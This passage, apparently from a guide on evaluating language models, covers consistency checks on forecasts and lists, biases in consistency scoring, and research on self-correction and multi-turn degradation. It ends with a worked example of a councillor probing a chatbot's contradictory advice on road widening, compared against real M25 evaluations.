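Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can check their accuracy until the outcome is known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing such answers against rules that must hold whatever the truth is, much like those in Pres and colleagues' consistency function. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong.

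Researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed four rules when forecasting. The probabilities of an event and its negation had to add up to 1, and paraphrases of a question had to get the same probability. Forecasts of quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, had to follow that direction from year to year. The probabilities also had to satisfy Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. GPT-4 seriously broke the negation rule on 10.9 percent of the questions and Bayes' rule on 58.8 percent.

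Those models are now old, but two findings are still useful for designing a test. The researchers asked exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the serious violations they had seen with paraphrases. They also found that fixing one kind of inconsistency didn't fix the others. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation cut serious negation violations to 2.9 percent, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

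The method also works on judgments. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered their criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, it denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. These decisions are inconsistent even if people disagree about who should get bail, because a worse record shouldn't help a suspect.

#### Turning an inconsistency into a bet

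One way to measure how badly probabilities conflict is to calculate how much a bettor could win from them with no risk. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if they win. A bettor sells the model one ticket on each, collecting 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Exactly one ticket will win, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.1. If the probabilities added up to 0.9, the bettor would buy both tickets instead and again make 0.1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

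The fixed-price bet penalizes every gap of 0.1 equally. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a market in which the price moves as the bettor trades. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, the bettor's guaranteed profit in that market is only about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they yield about 0.057. The heavier penalty makes sense because 0.89 implies a probability of 0.11 for the negation, which is 11 times the stated 0.01, whereas 0.6 and 0.5 are fairly close. The researchers counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

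They applied ten checks to a range of models and compared the results with the models' accuracy on questions whose answers were known by the time of the study. One particularly informative check requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. In the earlier example of the rail strike, a 50 percent chance of a strike and an 80 percent chance of a late delivery if the strike happens mean a 40 percent chance of both. Models that broke this rule more were worse forecasters, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

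Some of this correlation arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a general knowledge test also predicted forecasting errors, though less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment but didn't reliably become more accurate. Improving accuracy to increase consistency may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which training a model on forecast outcomes reduced its consistency violations on the same benchmark.

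More recent models still give incoherent forecasts, though the incoherence can be small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found incoherent forecasts in all 15 models it compared. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock's next day, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. A bettor could have made a guaranteed profit averaging about 0.2 percent of the amount staked, and at least 1 percent in six of the 100 cases.

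A model's forecasts can be coherent and still be bad. A model that gives every event a probability of 50 percent passes the negation and paraphrase checks without knowing anything. A model that is always certain can pass too, since 100 percent for an event and 0 percent for its negation add up to 100 even if the event never happens. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that larger models seemed more coherent partly because they had become "more confidently degenerate", and that its betting measure couldn't distinguish this from real improvement.

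### Asking for a list, then for each item

Some tests require no probabilities at all. Bach (2025), in *Seriously Testing LLMs*, describes one that he developed with his fellow software tester Michael Bolton for a class. It measures whether a model is consistent about what a text contains:

1. Give the model a text and ask it to list every item of some kind, such as the ingredients in a recipe.
2. Repeat the request at least ten times.
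3. For each item on any of the lists, ask the same number of times whether it appears in the text.

A consistent model would produce the same list every time and never deny an item it had listed. The *miss rate* is the share of possible mentions that are missing from the lists. If ten lists contain 14 different items between them, perfect consistency would mean 140 mentions, so 126 mentions give a miss rate of 10 percent. The *repudiation rate* is the share of direct questions about listed items that the model answers by denying that the item is there.

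Bach tried this on four models with a short text containing four recipes, asking only for the ingredients of the apple pie. GPT-4.1 never denied an ingredient it had listed, while a Llama model denied every one. Adding two sentences that told the models to ignore the other recipes made most of them more consistent. Strangely, Google's Gemma denied egg every time with this longer prompt, and denied nothing else, although with the original prompt it had listed egg every time and never denied it.

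The results come from one easy task and mostly weak models, and Bach agrees that they are hard to generalise. They also show that a repudiation can be an improvement. With the shorter prompt, several models listed ingredients from the other recipes. A model that later denied these were in the apple pie was correcting its mistake.

### What can distort the score

#### Automated judges

Measuring consistency can take thousands of comparisons, so researchers often use a language model to judge whether two answers agree. The judge's errors tend to make the tested models look more alike in consistency. Suppose one model is consistent on 95 percent of tests and another on 60 percent, and the judge mislabels 10 percent of the pairs that agree and 10 percent of the pairs that don't. The first model will appear consistent on 86 percent (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) and the second on 58 percent, so the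 gap shrinks from 35 points to 28.

A human judge may be no better than a language model. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which graded software designs against detailed criteria, a language model agreed with a human reviewer 89.9 percent of the time, and two human reviewers agreed with each other 89.6 percent of the time. A tester should still read a sample of the judge's decisions, including some where it found no problem. After an automated checker marked 37 of 200 outputs as not following instructions, Mancoridis and Hitzig read ten of the 37 and found that all ten had followed them.

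Averages can also hide contradictions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five models 270 questions ten times each, and counted a model as consistent on a question if the average support between its replies was above a set threshold. By this standard, Claude 4.7 was consistent on 92 percent of the questions. But two of its replies about HTTPS, the system that secures web connections, contradicted each other. According to one, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, while according to the other it guarantees only encryption. Both replies had received high marks for quality.

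#### Ambiguous questions

If a question has two reasonable readings, a model can give different answers without contradicting itself. "When did the museum open?" could get "1897" in one conversation and "9 a.m." in another. Models seldom mention which reading they chose. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 27 of 471 answers to questions with missing context stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

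Bach's recipe shows how easily this affects a score. The correct list has 12, 13 or 14 items, depending on whether "butter" and "unsalted butter" count as one ingredient or two and whether the varieties of apple count separately. A tester should settle such questions in the prompt or accept every reasonable answer.

#### Excluded items

Researchers often have to leave out tests that don't make sense for a particular model. Mancoridis and Hitzig dropped a test if the model couldn't name a single concept behind the question (15 percent of cases), or if it got the original multiple-choice question wrong (13 percent). They also dropped it if the model refused to write a deliberately flawed explanation, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did.

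Dropping the questions a model got wrong can make it look more consistent than it is. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and is consistent on 90 percent of those, but on only half of the other 20. Its overall rate is 82 percent, but a tester who drops the wrong answers will report 90 percent. The dropped questions also differ from model to model, so two models' scores may not cover the same questions.

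#### Incomplete logs

A tester who records only whether each answer was right can't work out how consistent the answers were, because the record doesn't show whether the wrong ones agreed with each other. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example in which 8 of 20 answers to a question are correct. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, 49 percent of the pairs of answers match. If they are all different, only 15 percent do.

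The missing information matters even more for majority voting over samples, which Gui and colleagues studied. Among nine of the 20 answers drawn at random, the most common one is correct 20.5 percent of the time in the first case and 97.8 percent in the second. Keeping the full text of every answer avoids the problem and lets someone recheck the judge's decisions later.

#### Vagueness and refusals

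A model can also avoid contradicting itself by making few claims. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025), a study of rumours and little-known facts about North Korea, gave Gemini a consistency score of 0.92. But Gemini refused to answer 40 percent of the time, and its refusals matched each other.

Suppose a tester asks each of two models the same 100 questions twice. The tester counts refusals as vague, along with replies such as "it depends" that give no further detail.

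| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Definite both times, and matching | 81 | 29 |
| Definite both times, but conflicting | 9 | 1 |
| Vague both times | 10 | 70 |
| Consistency rate, counting vague replies as matching | 91% | 99% |
| Consistency rate, definite answers only | 90% | 97% |

Model B has the higher rate by either method, but it gave a definite answer and stuck to it on only 29 questions, compared with 81 for Model A. Leaving out the vague replies doesn't make the comparison fair, because Model B may have given definite answers only to the easiest questions. The tester should therefore report the number of definite answers next to the rate, and compare the models on the questions both answered definitely.

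## Whether questioning does better than a direct answer

A model can become more consistent under questioning without giving a better answer. To learn whether the questions helped, a tester has to compare the final answer with the one the same model gives without questioning.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a tester asks a model what caused the First World War, questions it about its reply for ten turns, then asks for a final answer. If the final answer is better than the first, the questioning may not be the reason, because the model has also generated far more text, made several attempts and received more detailed instructions. The tester can separate these explanations by giving the same model the same question in five ways.

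| Arm | What the model receives | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question | None; this is the baseline |
| Longer direct answer | The question, with instructions to reason at length and look for conflicts | Extra text and better instructions |
| Majority voting over samples | The question many times | Repeated attempts |
| Empty follow-ups | The question, then "Please go on" ten times | Extra turns |
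| Questioning | The question, then questions about its claims | The questions themselves |

The last four arms should use about the same amount of computation, including any hidden reasoning. No two essays about the war will match, so instead of voting, the tester can have the model write several essays and pick the best. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a review by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists this approach among the methods that self-correction should have to outperform.

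Scorers shouldn't know which method produced an answer, so the tester should remove giveaways such as "On reflection". If scorers would prefer the answer produced by questioning 60 percent of the time, the test needs about 200 questions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that preference from random choice.

Some early tests of self-correction gave the second attempt an unfair advantage. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined one that asked a model to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Only the follow-up prompt made clear that the text had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran the test with GPT-3.5, the follow-up raised coverage from 53 to 61.1 percent of the concepts. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the direct answer covered 81.8 percent, and the follow-up lowered this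 to 75.1 percent.

Other tests used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions then rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent after up to two further tries. But each question had five options, so two different guesses among the remaining four would include the right answer half the time, which would have raised accuracy to 87.9 percent.

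### Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification is one of the better-supported cases of a model improving its answer by questioning itself. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. *Draft.* Asked for politicians born in New York, the model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
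2. *Plan questions.* The model writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. *Answer them.* The model answers Chicago for Clinton, New York for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. *Revise.* With the draft and these answers in its context, the model writes a new list, which keeps Trump, drops Clinton and Bloomberg, and adds Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The researchers tried several versions of the third step. In the *joint* version, the model plans and answers the questions in one go, with the draft still in the context. In the *two-step* version, it answers them in a new prompt that leaves the draft out. The *factored* version also leaves the draft out and puts each question in its own prompt.

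The table shows the results for Llama 65B on 56 questions that asked for people in a given profession born in a given city.

| Version | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Leaving out the draft increased the share of correct names on 55 harder list questions. The share was 12 percent for the direct answer, 15 percent for the joint version, and 21 to 22 percent for the two versions without the draft. This is consistent with Tsui's finding that models have a blind spot for errors in their own turn. Giving each question its own prompt did not consistently improve results further.

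Most of the improvement on the city questions came from deleting names. The two-step version removed about three quarters of the wrong names, but also about a third of the right ones, so it suits a reader who wants one reliable name better than one who wants a long list. But on 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, the factored version found more of the right answers, 46 percent compared with 38 percent for direct answers.

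These tests compared the method with ordinary answers and with step-by-step answers from a different model, but not with majority voting that used the same amount of computation. The improvement over a direct answer could therefore come partly from the extra computation. The evidence is stronger that leaving out the draft helps, because the joint version also wrote and answered verification questions.

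Kamoi and colleagues regard Chain-of-Verification as an exception because it suits answers that split into parts that are easy to check. For example, a model can more easily say where Clinton was born than list politicians born in New York. An account of the First World War contains some claims that are easy to check, such as dates and names, but whether the alliances mattered more than the arms race is no easier to judge as a separate question. The method also relies on the model's existing knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, a model may confirm its own wrong answers.

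### Asking a model to review its reasoning

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler approach, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, then answers again. Nobody tells it whether the first answer was right. The table shows accuracy before and after the reviews.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
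| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | School mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

The reviews did correct some errors. In one problem, a host needed 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, but it found the double counting when it reviewed its answer. On the mathematics questions overall, however, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct.

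The wording of the review prompt affected how much accuracy fell. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to report any serious problems, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5 to 88 percent after one review. When it was asked to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 91 percent, which is one fewer correct answer out of 200. Some of the smaller drops may therefore be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answered mathematics problems, read one another's answers and revised their own. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time, and two rounds of debate raised this to 83 percent. But debate used nine answers per problem, and a majority vote over nine independent answers did better, at 88.2 percent.

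Kamoi and colleagues reviewed studies up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to give themselves. Correction did work when the feedback came from a dependable outside source, such as program output or web search results. It also worked after models were trained on many examples of feedback, often more than 100,000. Models could usually improve an answer once they had good feedback, but they had difficulty producing that feedback themselves.

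The negative results may apply less to questioning, because a questioner who has found two conflicting claims can show the model both, whereas "Review your answer" gives it no hint of where to look. Showing the conflict is a kind of feedback, though it doesn't reveal which claim is false. Methods that work from specific conflicts have had mixed results. Maieutic prompting beat majority voting on an early version of GPT-3, while REFLEX hardly changed accuracy.

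### What a long conversation costs

Questioning also lengthens the conversation, which can make answers worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting and wants 60. When the task came in pieces, a simulated user first asked how long before Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, then revealed one fact per turn.

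The paper's main result is that average performance fell from 90 to 65 percent. Averaging the relative losses across every model and task gives a larger drop, 39 percent. When the user listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept about 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and build on that early answer. Their results also varied more, with good and bad runs of the same task differing by about 50 points on average.

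Laban's models had to start before they knew the whole problem, whereas a model questioned about a finished answer had the full problem from the beginning. The 25-point fall is therefore not an estimate of how much questioning lowers performance. Two models translated a document a few sentences at a time with no measurable loss, probably because they could handle each turn separately.

In a more relevant experiment, the user ended some conversations by repeating all the pieces in a single message. GPT-4o scored 59.1 percent without this repetition, 76.6 percent with it, and 90.9 percent when it received the same pieces in a fresh context. The last message contained everything it needed, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points. Laban and colleagues advise users to consolidate their information and start again. After a questioning session, the equivalent is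 to paste the original question and the revised list of claims into a fresh context and ask for the final answer there.

Handa and Azad (2026) also found losses in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, which tested ten models on questions that required combining several facts. Revealing a question in pieces lowered the average score by 17 percent when the models answered from memory, and by 11.7 percent when a search system supplied documents based on the whole conversation. These tasks differ from Laban's, so the smaller losses don't show that models have improved.

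Reasoning seems to help more than it used to. The two reasoning models in Laban's test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. But *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning raised scores on long conversations by 7.1 to 14 points in five model families. The gains were smallest on tests of whether a model could avoid acting too soon.

Two medical studies suggest that follow-up questions can make a model less reliable. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59 on the next. The later questions may have been harder, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models could keep a correct answer over several turns, but struggled to keep declining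 to answer when a user made repeated wrong suggestions. A questioner who keeps proposing ways to resolve a contradiction may therefore lead a model to abandon a justified "I can't tell".

### Models that check themselves before replying

Reasoning models can now check and revise their work before they answer. This makes a direct answer harder to beat and makes the losses Huang and colleagues measured in 2023 a poor guide to current models. A fair test now compares a questioning session with a single reply from the same reasoning model, using the same amount of computation.

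Having a model review its own answer still doesn't reliably improve it. *RefineBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields and scored the answers against checklists. Most models gained little from revising their own answers over five turns. Reasoning models struggled too, because they kept improving the points they had already covered and missed the others. Most models improved considerably when they received guiding feedback.

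A fair test therefore has to account for what the questioner knows. If the questioner asks "What about the railway timetables?", the model receives an idea as well as a question. The tester can give the same idea to the other arms of the test, or limit the questioner to claims the model has already made.

Developers can also train a model to question itself, as Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did in *Do I Really Know?* with a method called VeriFY. To make each training example, they had a model answer a trivia question. A stronger model then wrote a second question to test that answer, perhaps by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implied. The first model answered the second question without its first answer in the context, then tried the original question again with the new exchange in the context. If a judge decided that the two answers to the original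 question agreed, the example ended with an answer. Otherwise, it ended with the model declining to answer.

Some examples contained false answers. The researchers left these in the text but did not train the model to write them, so that it would learn to check answers without learning the false ones.

The table compares VeriFY with the untrained model and with a simpler method, in which the model answers the same question repeatedly and declines to answer if its responses conflict.

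| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Untrained | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| | Repeated answers | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| | VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Untrained | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.8% |
| | Repeated answers | 54.9% | 6.9% | 38.1% |
| | VeriFY | 60.9% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| | Repeated answers | 58.4% | 2.1% | 39.5% |
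| | VeriFY | 75.0% | 10.1% | 15.0% |

VeriFY removed between a third and 70 percent of the wrong answers, but none of the models got more questions right. As with the lists in Chain-of-Verification, the benefit came from withholding doubtful claims. With Gemma, VeriFY gave slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones than repeated answers did. With Qwen and Llama, repeated answers avoided more errors than VeriFY, but lost about two right answers for each extra error avoided. Repeated answers are therefore better for those two models only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good.

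The models were small, and the questions had short, known answers. The training may not carry over to a question such as what caused the First World War, where a model could avoid taking a position on any disputed point.

### Why making answers fit together can raise accuracy

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why making claims agree might make them more accurate. It defines *coherence* as the probability a model assigns to a whole set of answers, which is a broader idea than freedom from contradiction.

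In their example, a model gives a 30 percent chance to someone using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and a 17.5 percent chance to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Another combination also has mustard on burgers, which brings mustard's total for burgers to 35 percent, higher than mayonnaise's 30. Ketchup likewise has 35 percent for fries. If the model answers each question separately, it will not choose mayonnaise for either, even though mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair.

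The method looks for a coherent set of answers. It starts with an answer to every question, then picks one question and has the model answer it again with the other answers in the context, repeating this step many times. A questioner does something similar when asking a model to reconsider whether peahens lay eggs in light of its claims about female birds.

Questioning a model can make its answers more accurate because the model has learned from a lot of text how facts tend to go together. If those patterns are mostly right, a mistaken answer will often conflict with correct answers to related questions, and the model will tend to replace it.

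Qiu and colleagues also prove a limit on how misleading a coherent set can be. Suppose someone checks *N* randomly chosen questions against an answer key. With 95 percent probability, the share of right answers among those checked will differ from the share in the whole set by no more than

√((2*b* + log₂ *e* + log₂ 20) ÷ 2*N*)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *b* measures how improbable the set is, in bits. A set with a probability of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, has *b* = 20. With 1,000 checked questions, the limit is about 15 percentage points for that set and about 45 for a set with *b* = 200. A good score on the checked questions is therefore less likely to be a fluke if the whole set is coherent.

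An ordinary questioning session has no answer key. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a model's earlier training can take its place, and they give an informal argument for this. They also stress that their results concern worst-case guarantees, which don't show that seeking coherence works better in practice than the alternatives.

The theory predicts that questioning will fail when the model has learned false patterns. If a misconception is common in the training text, the claims that go with it will support each other, and making the answers more coherent may entrench it. The search for coherent answers can also go too far and settle on ones that fit together well but are wrong.

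Their experiments show both the benefit and this second danger. They ran the method for 40 rounds on sets of 100 school mathematics problems, using the small model Llama 3.2 1B. With the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers, so the researchers mixed in answers the model gave without seeing its latest ones. Even with this change, the best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, well above the final result, but identifying that round would have required the answer key.

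The best setting replaced about 75 of the 100 answers in each round, which came to about 30 new answers per problem over the run. A natural comparison would therefore be majority voting over 30 samples per problem. Qiu and colleagues treat debate as a form of coherence-seeking with two sets of arguments, and in Huang's test, debate did worse than majority voting when both used the same amount of compute.

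Another experiment gives some support for comparing answers across related questions. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of about five difficult mathematics problems. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each solution separately. But the honest solutions scored higher on how much each one helped the model predict the others in its group. The model could use the connections between solutions even though it was probably too weak to check the solutions themselves.

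### Which outcomes researchers have tested

"Better" can refer to at least four outcomes, and a session can improve one while making another worse.

| Outcome | Existing evidence | Evidence on broad open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Many tests, mostly with short answers | Some, from checklists and short biographies |
| Conflicts found | Tests with planted or known conflicts | No fair comparison with a longer direct answer |
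| Quality of the reconciliation | Mostly tests with a known right answer | No fair comparison |
| Usefulness to the reader | Little direct evidence | No fair comparison |

Among tests of accuracy, the checklists in *RefineBench* come closest to assessing answers to a broad question, and answers scored better on them after specific feedback than after unaided revision. Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that Chain-of-Verification reduced false statements in biographies. Biographies are long, but readers can look up most of the claims in them. A question such as whether lying is ever right may have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy.

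Comparing the number of conflicts each method reports favours questioning, because a direct answer usually doesn't mention its own contradictions. The prompt for the longer direct answer should therefore also ask the model to list and repair any conflicts. A person would then check the conflicts reported under both methods, since the method with more may only have more false positives.

Blind scorers could compare reconciliations by applying the same tests to each, such as whether it decides new cases. The longer direct answer might also do well, because a model can sometimes notice and repair a conflict before it replies.

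Which answer is more useful depends on what the reader needs. One test would be to have a student read either the questioned answer or the longer direct answer about the First World War, then explain which causes historians dispute and why. If questioning works as it did in the list experiments, the questioned answer will contain fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. The test should also record how long each answer took to produce, since ten turns of questions may take an hour that the student could have spent reading a history book.

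## A questioning session worked through

A city councillor asks a chatbot, "How should our city reduce traffic congestion?" The session below starts with the chatbot's direct answer and ends with a score sheet. The dialogue, including the chatbot's replies, is invented for illustration, but the evidence about roads is real. Readers can copy the prompts as they are.

### Listing the claims

In its direct answer, the model recommends widening the ring road. Four paragraphs later, it warns that new road space tends to fill with new traffic. The councillor replies in the same conversation:

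> List every claim in your last answer that someone could agree or disagree with, including recommendations. Number them and put one on each line. Write each claim so that it makes sense by itself. Keep words such as "usually" and "some", and don't add, merge or correct anything.

The model returns eight claims.

| No. | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Widening the ring road from three lanes to four each way will ease congestion on it. |
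| 2 | New road space in a busy city tends to fill with new traffic. |
| 3 | A rush-hour charge for driving into the centre would reduce traffic there. |
| 4 | Better bus services would take some cars off the ring road. |
| 5 | Retiming the traffic lights would shorten queues at junctions. |
| 6 | The worst delays on the ring road come in the morning and evening rush hours. |
| 7 | Staggered working hours would spread rush-hour traffic over a longer period. |
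| 8 | The city should measure journey times before and after any change. |

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar task, but it tells the model to ignore opinions and return between 5 and 15 statements. Those instructions suit a search for factual errors, but here they could exclude claim 8, and the minimum may lead a model to pad a short answer. The councillor compares the list with the original reply because models often miss or reword claims when extracting them.

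### Checking the 28 pairs

Eight claims make 28 pairs. The councillor sends each pair in a fresh context, where the model has no earlier answer to defend:

> Here are two statements about the same city.
>
> A: [first claim]
>
> B: [second claim]
>
> They contradict each other if they cannot both be true. They are in tension if both could be true but one is a reason to doubt the other. Statements about different things are neither. Explain in one or two sentences how A and B are related, then answer "contradiction", "tension", "neither" or "can't tell".

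The definitions take up most of the prompt, but they can make the model's flags more accurate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* reports that 26.3 percent of a GPT model's flags were right when the prompt set out criteria for a contradiction, compared with 9.1 percent when it didn't. Some prompts count tension as contradiction. The one in *Privacy Washing* (2026) counts a company's practice as a contradiction if it "violates or undermines" a promise.

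The councillor doesn't ask for a confidence rating, which probably wouldn't help sort the flags. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, every conflict verdict on two test sets came with a stated confidence between 0.85 and 0.99.

The model flags two tensions, one between claims 1 and 2 and the other between claims 2 and 3. Its reasoning for the second is that a charge would clear some space in the centre and new traffic would then fill it.

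The councillor sends each flagged pair again in another fresh context, with this addition:

> Statement A comes from this passage: [paragraph]. Statement B comes from this passage: [paragraph]. Use the passages to decide what each statement means.

For long policy documents, Sami and colleagues supplied five clauses on each side of each flagged clause and marked which clause to judge. For a chatbot's reply, a paragraph of context is enough.

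The model again finds a tension between claims 1 and 2, but answers "neither" for claims 2 and 3. Anyone tempted by the emptier streets would also have to pay the charge, so it would still keep traffic down. The councillor reads both pairs and agrees that claims 1 and 2 are in tension and that the earlier flag on claims 2 and 3 was a false alarm.

### Putting the conflict to the model

The councillor now opens a copy of the original conversation and quotes the model's exact words:

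> You wrote, "[claim 1]" You also wrote, "[claim 2]" A check flagged these as a possible conflict, but such checks are often wrong. Can both be true as they stand? Explain, then say whether you would change either of them.

The model replies that both claims could be true for a while, but that claim 1 sounds like a promise of lasting relief, and claim 2 gives a reason to doubt that the relief would last. It offers to change claim 1.

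For the control challenge, the councillor opens a second copy and sends the same words with claims 5 and 7, which are plainly consistent. The model keeps both claims and explains that the lights affect how quickly a junction clears, while working hours affect when the cars arrive.

That is the right response, but one control challenge is a weak test. A model that gave in to 30 percent of such challenges would still pass a single one 70 percent of the time. If its responses were independent, it would pass five in a row only about 17 percent of the time, so running five is worthwhile when much depends on the answer.

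### A weak reconciliation and a strong one

In the first copy, the councillor asks for options:

> Suggest three different ways to deal with this conflict. You could withdraw a claim, limit when or where it applies, separate two meanings of a word, lower your confidence, or leave the conflict unresolved. For each, restate both claims in full, give the strongest objection, and say what the city should observe if you are right. Then say which you prefer.

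One of the model's options is to withdraw claim 1. The table shows the other two.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | "It depends on local conditions whether widening the ring road eases congestion." | "Widening the ring road will at first make rush-hour journeys shorter than today's. Over several years, extra traffic will use up some or all of the saving, unless something such as a charge holds traffic down." |
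| Claim 2 | "New road space sometimes fills with new traffic." | "New road space in a busy city tends to fill with new traffic over several years." |
| What the city should observe | "Results will vary." | Shorter rush-hour journeys after one year. By year five, more traffic growth than on similar roads that nobody widened. |
| What would count against it | Nothing | No saving after one year, or no extra traffic growth by year five |

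The weak version is probably true, but it removes the tension by no longer predicting anything. The councillor would learn less from it than from the original answer.

The strong version, which the model prefers, is hard to disprove because it includes the words "some or all". Almost any journey time in year five would fit, as long as a little of the saving had gone. The comparison with other roads is therefore the better test of the long-run half of the claim.

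### What happened on a real ring road

Transport research supports the distinction between short-run and long-run effects. In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, Goodwin (2026) concludes that road capacity built to relieve congestion is likely to bring extra traffic. The effect is usually larger after five or ten years than after one. The extra trips benefit the people who make them but delay everyone else.

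In 2014, the operator of the M25, the motorway that circles London, added a fourth lane between junctions 23 and 27 by converting the hard shoulder. According to The Conversation's *Road building is supposed to cut congestion and boost the economy*, traffic flowed faster a year after opening, but the gain had disappeared by the second year.

National Highways' five-year evaluation, *M25 junctions 23 to 27 all lane running*, found that traffic rose by 22 percent between 2012 and 2019, though it might have grown by 12 to 17 percent anyway. Journey times stayed about the same or got slightly longer. From Monday to Thursday, the average clockwise trip between 3 and 8 p.m. rose from 17 minutes 13 seconds to 18 minutes 45 seconds.

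Widening worked better on another stretch of the M25. National Highways' *M25 junctions 16 to 23 widening and controlled motorway* reports that traffic there also grew faster than the background trend on average, but most journeys were still quicker after five years. Anticlockwise morning trips were 19 minutes shorter on average. The operator had also introduced variable speed limits, so the extra lane may not account for all of the improvement. The reconciled claim would still be wrong if it said that new traffic always uses up the whole time saving, so it has to keep the vaguer "some or all".

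The two cases also show why the revised claim includes the words "shorter than today's". National Highways argues that journeys between junctions 23 and 27 would have been slower still with only three lanes. Widening can therefore leave journeys no faster than before but faster than they would have been without it, and "ease congestion" could refer to either comparison.

The comparison with similar roads comes from a dispute over how to measure the extra traffic. Goodwin explains that official evaluations for many years compared traffic on a new road with the original forecast. The forecasts had overestimated general traffic growth, which hid some of the traffic that the new roads had attracted. Comparing the road with unimproved ones avoids this problem.

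### Applying the reconciliation to a tram line

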